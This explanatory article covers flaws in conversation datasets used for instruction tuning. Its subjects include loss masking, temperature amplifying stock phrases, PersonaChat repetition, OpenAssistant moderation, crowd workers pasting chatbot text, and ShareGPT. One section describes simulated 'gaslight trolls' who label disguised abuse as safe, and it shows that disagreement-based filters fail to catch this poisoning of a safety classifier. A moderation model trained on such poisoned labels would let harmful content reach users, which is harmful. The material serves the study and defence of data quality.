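# Artifacts and Undesirable Patterns in Conversation Datasets Used for Instruction Tuning

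## How conversations train a chatbot and how their flaws are learned

A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns part of its manner from recorded conversations. Developers gather dialogues between a user and an assistant into a conversation dataset, then train a language model to produce the assistant's side. Paid writers supply some of these dialogues, chatbot users supply others, and language models write many of the rest. Large collections usually contain material that nobody meant to teach, such as fragments of web pages, hundreds of copies of one request, spam, refusals of harmless questions, abusive exchanges, and conversations in which the assistant keeps repeating itself. Some of this material consists of artifacts, which are patterns that come from how people collected or processed a dataset and not from the behaviour the model is meant to learn.

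Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer a question and stop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued into other topics, including the governor of Florida and a gambling law. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on example requests and answers. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a model of about a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps on No Robots, a dataset of human-written examples, it gives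 concise answers and stops where it should.

### The training loss

For training, a program joins each conversation into one string of tokens, with a label before every message to mark its role. Suppose a conversation has three turns, each a user message and the assistant's reply. The string starts with a user label and the question "How do I descale a kettle?" An assistant label follows, then the reply "Boil equal parts water and white vinegar, wait an hour and rinse," and a marker for the end of the reply. The other two turns follow with the same labels. In the second, the user asks "Can I use lemon juice instead?" and the assistant gives a poor answer, "As an AI language model, I cannot use lemon juice." In the third, the user writes "I meant in the kettle," and the assistant replies, "Yes, the juice of two lemons in a full kettle will do."

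Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned models on twelve public datasets in a format of this sort. In slightly different notation, their loss is

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. The factor $m_j$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the total, which means raising the probability of whatever the assistant wrote in the record.

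Developers call the zeros a mask. The user's words stay in $t_{<j}$, so the model's predictions still depend on them, but the model does not learn to write them. The Vicuna Team (2023) trained an early open chatbot with the loss computed only on its output, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same rule for a model from August 2026.

The formula does not account for the quality of an answer. Every token of the lemon-juice refusal has $m_j = 1$, as do the tokens of the two useful replies, so training makes the model more likely to refuse similar questions. The refusal is also part of the context for the last reply, and Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReSURE* that errors in early turns spread to later ones through this context. They further tuned an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of several conversation datasets. The model's score on MT-Bench, a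 set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 graded out of ten, fell from 7.13 to 6.08 with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had published. It fell to 6.20 with the volunteer-written OpenAssistant and was almost unchanged at 7.14 with WildChat, a log from a free chat service. The drops are hard to attribute to spreading errors in particular, because any answers weaker than those in Meta's own tuning data could have lowered the score.

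Developers can compute the loss on every assistant reply in a conversation or only on the last one, and Lambert describes both practices as common. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 count every reply for the version that answers directly, and only the last reply for the version that writes out its reasoning first. The second version could still learn the lemon-juice refusal, because the developers also cut each multi-turn conversation into as many as five training samples, each ending at a different assistant reply. In the sample that ends at the refusal, the refusal is the target.

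How the loss is weighted also affects how much a model learns from a flawed reply. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes dividing each turn's loss by the number of tokens in that turn, and credits this with better accuracy in complex multi-turn conversations. The method also gives short replies more weight, including flawed ones. If a conversation contains a 12-token refusal and a good 388-token answer, the refusal gets 3% of the weight when all tokens count equally and half when all turns do.

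Masking the user's words is only a convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes computing the loss on the request as well, leaving out only role labels and similar template text. In a single comparison on mathematics in African languages, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 39.4 without the mask and 38.7 with it, a small difference. Dropping the mask also trains the model to write users' spelling mistakes, spam and insults, so the quality of users' messages matters more.

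### How a model can exaggerate a flaw

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 30% of the answers to how-to questions in a dataset open with a disclaimer, and that seven other openings have 10% each. A perfectly fitted model gives the disclaimer a probability of 0.3. How often users then see it depends on the temperature, a setting $T$ that someone chooses when the model generates text. The standard formula, whose properties Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work out, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

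$$p_T(k) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the disclaimer opens 30% of answers. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the disclaimer has weight $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the other seven openings together have $7 \times 0.1^2 = 0.07$. The disclaimer's share is then 0.09 divided by 0.16, or about 56%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely opening approaches 1. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) calls this limit by its common name, greedy decoding. At this limit every how-to answer begins with the disclaimer, although only 30% of the training answers did.

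Temperatures below 1 are common. Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, ran many of the benchmarks for its Qwen3.5 2B model at 0.6 in the mode that reasons before answering. At that temperature, the disclaimer in the example would reach 47%.

The calculation treats the opening as a single choice among eight, but real models pick one token at a time and apply the temperature to each pick. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) points out that this generally gives a different result from applying it to whole sequences, and that taking the most likely token at every step may not produce the most likely text. Suppose that every disclaimer begins with "As", five of the other openings begin with "To", and the remaining two each begin with a different word. At the first token, "To" has probability 0.5 and "As" has 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the share of "As" is 0.09 divided by 0.36, or 25%, which is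 *less* than its share in the data, and under greedy decoding the disclaimer never appears. So a flaw grows most readily when its examples share their first words and the good answers vary in theirs, a description that fits stock phrases fairly well.

Some evidence suggests that tuning changes the opening of an answer most. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their pretrained versions token by token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens in a tuned Llama 2 model's answers were also ranked first by the pretrained model, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, including "However", words of apology and safety disclaimers, and the differences were largest near the start of an answer. That model had also been trained on human preferences, but two other models with instruction tuning alone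 showed a similar pattern. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a wider effect, with shifts in all kinds of tokens and more words borrowed from the tuning data. In one of its comparisons, a model tuned on a thousand long, well-structured answers lengthened its reply with invented facts, while a model tuned on simplified versions of those answers did not.

Developers often train new models on the output of old ones. By the same arithmetic, a second model fitted perfectly to answers that the first gave at temperature 0.5, and itself sampled at 0.5, would open with the disclaimer 92% of the time. Experiments with similar training loops have found milder effects. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, implanted a trait such as flattery or superstitious optimism in a model and then tuned successive models, each on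 its predecessor's answers. Under instruction tuning, the trait mostly persisted or faded. The optimism grew in runs with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Traits grew reliably only under direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, and mostly when each cycle continued from the previous model's parameters. Roe and colleagues measured the strength of a trait with an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers. This differs considerably from counting how many answers open with the same phrase, so the risk for stock phrases remains partly unresolved.

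### Four sources of conversations

Crowd-sourced data are dialogues that paid workers or volunteers write for the dataset. User-shared data are conversations that chatbot users chose to publish and someone else later collected. A service log is a chat service's record of conversations with users who agreed to be recorded. In model-generated conversations, language models write both sides, or a model answers prompts that developers prepared. A teacher model is one whose answers another model learns to imitate.

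The sources differ in size, number of turns and reply length. In the versions that Wang and colleagues used, the crowd-sourced OpenAssistant had 34,795 examples averaging 1.6 turns, and ShareGPT had 168,864 averaging 3.2. Baize, which ChatGPT generated, had 210,311 examples averaging 3.1 turns, and its replies were about a seventh as long as ShareGPT's. Lambert notes that human-written sets of around 10,000 examples were among the best soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large model-generated sets now work best on most tasks.

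Labels for these sources can mislead. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues 129 public datasets, lists ShareGPT as human-generated. That is reasonable for a study of prompts, since people typed them. But when the user's words are masked, a model that trains on ShareGPT imitates ChatGPT's replies, much as it would with Baize. The replies in a service log also come from a chatbot. Of the four sources, only crowd-sourced data can be made without a teacher model, and even then a worker may paste in a chatbot's answer.

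### Six kinds of flaw

| Kind of flaw | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processing debris | Text or damage left by copying, converting or cutting a conversation | The words of a "Copy code" button appear in the middle of a Python answer |
| Duplicates and templates | Identical conversations, or near-duplicates that follow one pattern | Two hundred requests for a product description differ only in the product's name |
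| Spam or poor answers | Messages without effort or sense, and replies that are wrong or useless | A question about tax forms gets the reply "just google it" |
| Policy violations | Sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise forbidden content | A user asks for a sexual story about a colleague, and the assistant writes it |
| Teacher mannerisms | Habits of the teacher model that do not suit the request | A pasta recipe opens with a reminder that the writer is an AI |
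| Faults of the whole dialogue | Repetition, drift from the topic, or the wrong form of answer across turns | The user asks for numbered steps and gets the previous turn's general advice again |

The categories overlap, and not everything in them is an artifact. A button's text is an artifact of copying, but an abusive message in a service log may accurately record what a user wanted.

Faults that span a whole dialogue are the hardest to see because each reply can look acceptable on its own. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, read banking customer-service conversations and found later turns that strayed from the user's original purpose, long stretches of small talk at the end, and open-ended advice where the user needed concrete steps. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, examined conversations between two models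 for digression and for role-flipping, in which one speaker takes over the other's part. They distinguish a dataset's flaws from the effects on models trained on it, and they studied only the flaws of these simulated dialogues. This distinction matters because a flaw that is easy to find may do little damage. Lambert observes that a model can recover from some noise in its instruction-tuning data when further stages of training follow.

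Whether a pattern counts as a flaw also depends on what the developer wants from the data. In one of Lambert's examples of message formats, a user asks the assistant how it is doing, and it replies that it is just a computer program and has no feelings. The disclaimer is an honest answer to that question, but it would be a mannerism at the start of a recipe. Mannerisms of this sort run through UltraChat, a large model-generated dataset from 2023. The same is true of refusals. Lin and colleagues found that tuning made words such as "sorry" and "cannot" more likely, but a developer who wants a model to turn down dangerous requests needs examples that contain them.

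Toxic messages are also useful for building a moderation classifier, a model that marks text as hateful, sexual or otherwise against a policy, because the developer has to train it on examples of such text. In instruction tuning, the effect of abuse depends largely on whether the user or the assistant writes it. If a user writes an insult and the assistant replies calmly, the mask keeps the insult out of the targets and the model learns the calm reply. If the assistant replies with an insult, or if the developer also computes the loss on the user's words, the model learns to write insults.

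## Crowd-written dialogues from 2018 to 2023: repetition, trolls and uneven contributors

Before chatbot output was good enough to train on, dialogue researchers used film subtitles, Twitter and Reddit threads, or conversations they paid people to write. Paying writers gave researchers more control over the content, but the conversations also reflected the rules of the writing task.

### PersonaChat and its rules

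Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, collected the PersonaChat dataset on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers first wrote 1,155 personas, each describing a character's hobbies, family or work in at least five short sentences. Other workers reworded every persona so that a model could not succeed just by matching vocabulary. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each of them a persona, and asked them to chat and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages.

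Several regularities in PersonaChat are artifacts of this procedure. Messages have at most 15 words because the task set that limit. The workers hardly ever quote their personas word for word, because a string-matching check rejected messages that did. In an early trial the workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well as answer them, and paid a bonus for good dialogues. Few people talk to an assistant the way two strangers talk in one sample conversation, which covers *Game of Thrones*, the ages of one speaker's four children and a supply of Cheetos within nine messages.

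### Repetition that did not come from the data

Models trained on PersonaChat often repeated themselves, which the workers rarely did in their dialogues. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 configurations of a small neural network trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and then on PersonaChat. By default, the model wrote with beam search, which extends several candidate replies word by word and keeps the most probable ones. For each configuration, more than 100 crowd workers held a six-turn chat with the model and rated it on eight qualities, including how engaging it was and how much it repeated itself.

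In the human dialogues, 4.65% of the two-word sequences in a message had already appeared in an earlier message by the same speaker. With beam search, the model's figure was 46.85%, so it is unlikely to have learned this much repetition by imitating the data. See and colleagues also tried to train a version with an adjustable level of repetition, but failed because the data contained too few repetitive examples.

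Much of the distortion came from how the model generated text. People used a question mark in 28.8% of their PersonaChat messages. The model used one in 80.9% of its messages under beam search and 6.5% under greedy decoding. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the decoding method alone pushed the rate far above or far below the human level. A developer whose chatbot repeats itself should therefore measure repetition in the training data before blaming the data.

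To reduce repetition, See and colleagues changed how the model chose words. They lowered the score of any word that would complete a word pair from one of its earlier messages, and ruled out repeated content words altogether. Repeated pairs fell to 0.73%, well below the human rate. The model's average engagingness score rose from 2.35 to 2.89 out of 4, compared with 3.31 for human partners. The penalty also made questions less frequent, because many begin with the same pair, such as "do you" or "what is". When the researchers set the model to ask a question in every message, only 80% of its messages contained one until they relaxed the penalty.

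The most engaging version asked questions in about 66% of its messages, more than twice the human rate, and scored 3.07. Judges therefore do not always prefer a model that matches the statistics of human data, although See and colleagues suspect that people would tolerate constant questions less outside a task about getting acquainted.

### Comparing whole conversations

Many researchers at the time evaluated dialogue models on single messages. They took a conversation between two people, let each model write the next message, and asked a judge which was better. This is cheap, but it misses almost all of the repetition. Within single messages, the beam-search model repeated 0.32% of its word pairs, slightly less than the human 0.38%. "What do you do for a living?" is a good message unless the same speaker has already asked it twice.

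The usual alternative was to have someone chat with a model and then score the conversation, but some people score more generously than others, and the first system a judge sees affects later scores. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) combined the two approaches. A judge sees two complete conversations side by side, ignores one speaker in each, and chooses between the other two speakers. The first comparison has a known answer because it sets a conversation between two people against one with a weak model, and the researchers discard the work of anyone who gets it wrong.

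They also tested how to phrase the question. About 20 judges per wording compared the same pair of conversations, in which one speaker was a highly repetitive model. When asked who was more boring, 69.6% gave the most common answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% with a longer question, in which judges had to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and pick the interesting one. For engagingness, judges agreed most (87.5%) when asked whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. Each figure comes from a single hand-picked pair, so small differences between wordings mean little.

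On Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about encyclopedia topics, ACUTE-Eval comparisons of four models and human speakers showed statistically significant differences for 8 of the 10 possible pairings, compared with 6 using individual scores. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) adopted ACUTE-Eval as its main human evaluation.

To save money, Li and colleagues also had judges compare self-chats, in which a model plays both speakers. The rankings mostly matched those from chats with people, but one model, built by the company Hugging Face, did much worse when it talked to itself. Judges preferred human speakers to it 64% of the time when it had chatted with people and 81% when it had chatted with itself. Another model opened nearly all its self-chats with the same greeting and the same answer, and roughly a tenth of its exchanges matched training examples. Both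 faults matter for datasets in which models write both sides, because a human partner can redirect a conversation that gets stuck, while a second copy of the model may not.

### Training a model away from repetition

See and colleagues suppressed repetition while the model was writing. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead. The ordinary loss can only raise the probability of text in the record. Their method adds a second term that lowers the probability of particular tokens. During training the model writes a reply $\hat{y}$ to a context $x$, and a program marks every token in it that belongs to a repeated phrase. The phrase may have appeared in the context or earlier in the reply itself. If $C_t$ contains the marked token at position $t$, or nothing if the program marked none there,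 the extra term is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\bigr)$$

and the total loss is the ordinary one plus $\alpha L_{\text{UL}}$, where the researchers choose the weight $\alpha$. A repeated token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to $L_{\text{UL}}$, and one at 0.1 adds only about 0.1.

On ConvAI2, a competition version of PersonaChat, penalising repetition during training cut the share of phrases copied from the context from 11.3% to 3.5%. The share repeated within a reply fell from 2.1% to 0.23%, compared with 0.04% for people. Repetition was worst on ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions, where the ordinary model duplicated 62% of the phrases in its own answers and people duplicated 1%. The penalty reduced the model's rate to 5.5%, and human judges preferred the new answers in a test of 150 comparisons. Penalising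 one kind of repetition could increase another. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a penalty on copying from the context cut copying by almost half but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%.

The same experiments give more evidence that decoding exaggerates what is common. Li and colleagues grouped words by frequency, with the most frequent group making up 40% of human usage. The ordinary model used those words 49% of the time with standard decoding, and 39% when they sampled from its full probabilities. Training had taught the model roughly the right frequencies, but the sampled replies overlapped less with what people had written than the replies from standard decoding did.

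A further experiment by Li and colleagues showed that flawed replies are useful for training if someone has labelled the flaw. They took pairs of sentences that crowd workers' labels marked as contradictory, such as a speaker who dislikes running and then loves it, and applied the extra term to the second sentence. When the model had to choose between a contradiction and a neutral sentence, it gave the neutral one the higher probability 18% of the time before this training and 78% afterwards. Li and colleagues suspect that contradictions initially did well because they share so many words with what came before.

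### Trolls among public users

Unlike paid workers, members of the public who try a free chatbot may have no reason to follow instructions, and some deliberately try to teach it bad behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how much damage such users do and how well a program can filter them out. They trained a small model to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users who contributed about ten each. "Helpers" labelled their messages correctly, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

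When all users were helpers, the classifier made errors on 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing exactly the mislabelled messages, which is possible only in a simulation, lowered it to 8%. The rate stayed above 4% because less data remained.

The practical filters all rely on disagreement. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. One filter drops every message on which the two disagree. Another drops all the messages of any user who disagrees with the model too often. A third does both. The last gives each message $x$ a score,

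$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, g(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's label and $g(x)$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other messages. Suppose the model gives a label probability 0.6, but the same user's other labels average 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 removes a message that would have passed on its own.

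| Filter | Error with helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's history helps a great deal against ordinary trolls, but only when combined with a check on single messages. Dropping whole users discards the correct labels that trolls sometimes give. The most successful filter also discarded many correct labels, since only 54% of the messages it removed had wrong ones.

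All the filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write only unsafe messages, disguise them by avoiding obvious bad words, and always label them safe. A filter based on disagreement needs some correctly labelled examples of the same kind, and there were none. The model learned from the trolls to classify disguised abuse as safe, so its predictions matched their labels. Removing suspicious messages caught only 12% of the mislabelled ones and produced a worse classifier than using no filter.

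These simulated users supplied labels, and the model trained on them did not write dialogue, so the error rates are little evidence of how a chatbot would turn out. The real-world proportions are also uncertain. In conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, crowd workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. They found 42% of those poor messages rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. On a labelled sample of 527 messages, a score that included the user's other messages again identified the poor ones better than a score based on each message alone.

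### OpenAssistant's message trees

OpenAssistant, a project associated with the open-source AI organisation LAION, asked volunteers from the public to write both the questions for an assistant and the assistant's answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection process in unusual detail.

Volunteers contributed one message at a time. A prompt from one person might receive assistant replies from two others, and each reply might receive further responses from people in the user's role, forming a tree of messages. Any path down from the first prompt is a conversation that a model can train on. Several people with different knowledge and habits may therefore have written the assistant's messages in a single dialogue. The settings changed over the course of the project, but those that Kilcher and colleagues list set a target of nine messages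 per tree and a maximum depth of five, which allows at most three turns in a conversation.

The website's five main tasks were writing a new prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, labelling a message, and ranking competing replies. So many people wanted to write prompts that the site used a lottery to choose which prompts would receive replies. Replying as the assistant took more work, often including outside research, and earned more points. Labellers marked whether a message was spam or broke the guidelines, and rated its quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales.

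Several reviewers looked at each new prompt before anyone could answer it, because a bad prompt would waste the work put into every reply below it. If several people marked a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Messages labeled as containing hate speech, sexual content or private details went to a human moderator. Points and public leaderboards encouraged good work. Contributors received a large part of the points for a message only after others had judged it, and they could lose points if others marked an answer as spam or voted it down.

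Moderators had a leaderboard of their own, the "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their messages. They could look through a suspicious person's work and delete one message or all of it. This is close to the approach that did best in the troll experiments, since it uses a person's whole record but lets moderators keep the good messages. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective for a small group of moderators overseeing thousands of contributors, but they give no figures for how much it caught.

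In OpenAssistant's written guidelines, the organisers told volunteers in the user's role to avoid spelling mistakes, attempts to override the assistant's purpose, and requests that the assistant could only refuse. Real users do all of these things, so a model tuned on conversations that follow the guidelines has fewer examples of them to learn from. The organisers also banned answers copied from ChatGPT, and they searched for and deleted messages with phrases such as "as a large language model". But they told volunteers answering questions about medicine, law or chemistry to warn that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong. A volunteer who followed that instruction might write nearly the same phrase, so a disclaimer in OpenAssistant is weak evidence that someone pasted an answer from a chatbot.

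### Who wrote OpenAssistant

More than 13,500 volunteers took part. The full dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 synthetic messages that were not written by people. The messages form 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of these (78%) are a lone prompt still waiting in the lottery. These prompts have no assistant reply, so a model trained with the usual masked loss learns nothing from them. Only 10,968 trees are complete. They contain 92,365 messages, about eight per tree, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend them for instruction tuning.

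A small number of very active people contributed a significant proportion of the data. English and Spanish dominate, the latter because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. In a survey with 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited these respondents, about 2% of the volunteers, through the project's chat server, so the true figures could be somewhat different. Still, the contributors are unlikely to resemble the general population. Their interests probably affect which questions appear in the dataset and which answers rank highest, and filtering out spam or abuse doesn't correct this.

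About 59% of the respondents agreed that the other contributors' messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed.

### What a toxicity score misses

To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of toxicity, on 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages in five languages. The deleted messages had higher average scores in all six categories. They averaged 1.97% for obscenity, compared with 0.57% for retained messages, 0.65% compared with 0.12% for attacks on an identity, and 1.39% compared with 0.18% for sexually explicit text.

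Even the deleted messages had an average obscenity score of only 1.97%, so at most about 3.9% of them could have scored 50% or higher, and only if all the rest scored zero. A filter with that threshold would therefore have missed at least 96% of what the moderators and volunteers removed. The same calculation for explicit text gives at least 97%.

Most of the deleted messages were evidently not obscene or explicit. According to Kilcher and colleagues, the reasons for deletion may include wrong facts and poor grammar, and a harmless message is also deleted if it replies to a deleted one. A toxicity score cannot detect factual errors or replies whose original question is missing.

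An automatic cutoff could also remove many messages that people had chosen to keep. The retained messages had lower average scores, but there were 21 times as many of them, so their total obscenity score (average times count) was about six times that of the deleted messages. Some of that total probably comes from tiny scores on innocent text, and some may come from offensive messages that moderators overlooked, but someone would have to read the messages to tell them apart.

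### Which OpenAssistant model was better

Kilcher and colleagues tuned several pretrained models on the data, including two versions of Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters. They trained one version only on the top-ranked OpenAssistant threads and the other on a mix of OpenAssistant and other instruction datasets.

| Test | Top-ranked threads | Broader mix | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
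| Vicuna Elo | 1192 | 1053 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Average on language-understanding tasks | 74.04 | 74.40 | not reported |

Vicuna Elo is a chess-style rating. On the standard scale, a lead of 139 points means winning about 69% of direct comparisons. By that measure, the top-ranked threads were clearly the better training data, and the model trained on them even outscored ChatGPT. But the model trained on the broader mix did much better than the other on OpenAI Evals, a collection of varied tasks, and also beat it on HumanEval, which tests programming. ChatGPT was far ahead of both models on these two tests.

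One plausible explanation is that volunteers ranked highly the kind of answer that also wins direct comparisons, while the additional datasets taught skills that the volunteers' questions rarely required. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not include a model trained on all OpenAssistant threads and no other data. Which dataset ranked higher depended on the test, so calling one conversation dataset "cleaner" or "better" means little without naming the test.

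Tuning on OpenAssistant data did not improve every model. Pythia-12B, another open model, averaged 60.33 on the language-understanding tasks before tuning and 60.28 after.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Crowd-sourced data is appealing because people write it, but this has been hard to guarantee since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT and summaries produced by ChatGPT. It marked 21 of 46 new summaries from June 2023 (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) with a much stricter threshold. The sample was small, and the stricter estimate has a confidence interval from 20% to 45%. But they also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier flagged none of the five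 summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to prevent the practice in a larger experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave a similar task to 720 people on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and estimated that 28% of the summaries came from a language model when workers faced no restrictions. Asking workers not to use one, and either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste, reduced this to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose summaries showed strong signs of one admitted it.

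The machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. Someone who reviews answers one at a time, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did, might therefore prefer the machine-written ones and gradually fill the dataset with text in a single style. Directly telling workers not to use a model also had a drawback, since those workers kept fewer keywords even when they apparently wrote the summary themselves.

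More recent estimates depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for pasted text and other signs of chatbot use. In groups of about 50, they flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. They could not independently confirm who had used a chatbot, and their definition included people who only had their grammar corrected. In a separate survey of around 800 Prolific users, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third reported using language models for some of their survey work.

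Fully automated respondents appear to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found little evidence of AI agents on most platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16% of cases showed signs of automation, though older survey bots were a more likely cause than AI agents.

None of these experiments measured people who write dialogues for instruction tuning, so the share of chatbot text in crowd-sourced conversations remains unknown, but some researchers do collect it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 38 had collected data to train models, and 44 had noticed answers from a language model. These 44 relied mostly on writing style and completion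 speed, so they could have missed many cases or suspected some innocent people. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspicious answers, while six kept them without any special treatment.

Some signs of chatbot use are more direct than writing style. About a third of the 44 had seen the kind of formatting marks that chatbots produce. In the Prolific experiment, one of the surest signs was text from ChatGPT's web page that workers had copied along with the answer.

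## User-shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and the debris they carried

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, people shared its answers as screenshots. Within days, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a free browser extension that added a button to ChatGPT's page for copying a whole conversation to a web page with a permanent link. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, people used it more than 4,500 times in the first few days. Eccleston's store listing, *ShareGPT*, later showed 40,000 users. Visitors to the site could browse other people's conversations, comment on them and save favourites, and programmers could download conversations through a public interface.

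ShareGPT gathered more than 400,000 conversations, according to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). About 90,000 of them were released as a dataset before the interface closed. The project's own description, preserved by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, is about sharing links with friends, so many users may not have expected to supply training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues built an alternative for people who do want to contribute. Their extension shows a banner while recording conversations with several chatbots, and waits 24 hours before uploading them so that users can delete anything they want to keep private.

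### Why Vicuna's developers used ShareGPT

OpenAI did not publish the data or methods behind ChatGPT, so developers of open models looked for ways to imitate its answers. Stanford's Alpaca, an early attempt, was trained on 52,000 single requests, each answered by an older OpenAI model. The data cost about $500 to generate, and the answers averaged only 65 tokens.

In March 2023 the Vicuna Team instead took about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT's public interface. The conversations had several turns, began with requests from real users, and contained much longer replies. A later version of the data, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), averaged 373 tokens per reply. Training the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna cost about $300.

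GPT-4 then graded answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 704 points in total, compared with 583 for Alpaca. The team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Vicuna's context window was four times as long as Alpaca's. Still, other developers soon treated ShareGPT as a standard resource, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) counted it among the best datasets for training models to follow instructions.

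### Who shares a conversation, and why

Tey and Eccleston invited people to share their "wildest" conversations. The most popular early pages included a five-paragraph explanation of the meaning of life, a picture of an American flag and a Harry Potter text adventure. Conversations that people choose to share probably contain fewer dull or private requests than ordinary use does.

Shared conversations also tend to be longer than those logged by free chat services. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.5 turns for ShareGPT, compared with 2.0 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.6 for WildChat, which are both logs of such services. The paper's own dataset, ShareChat, contains shared conversations from five chatbots and averages 4.6 turns. Half of its conversations have two turns or fewer, so a few very long dialogues account for much of that average.

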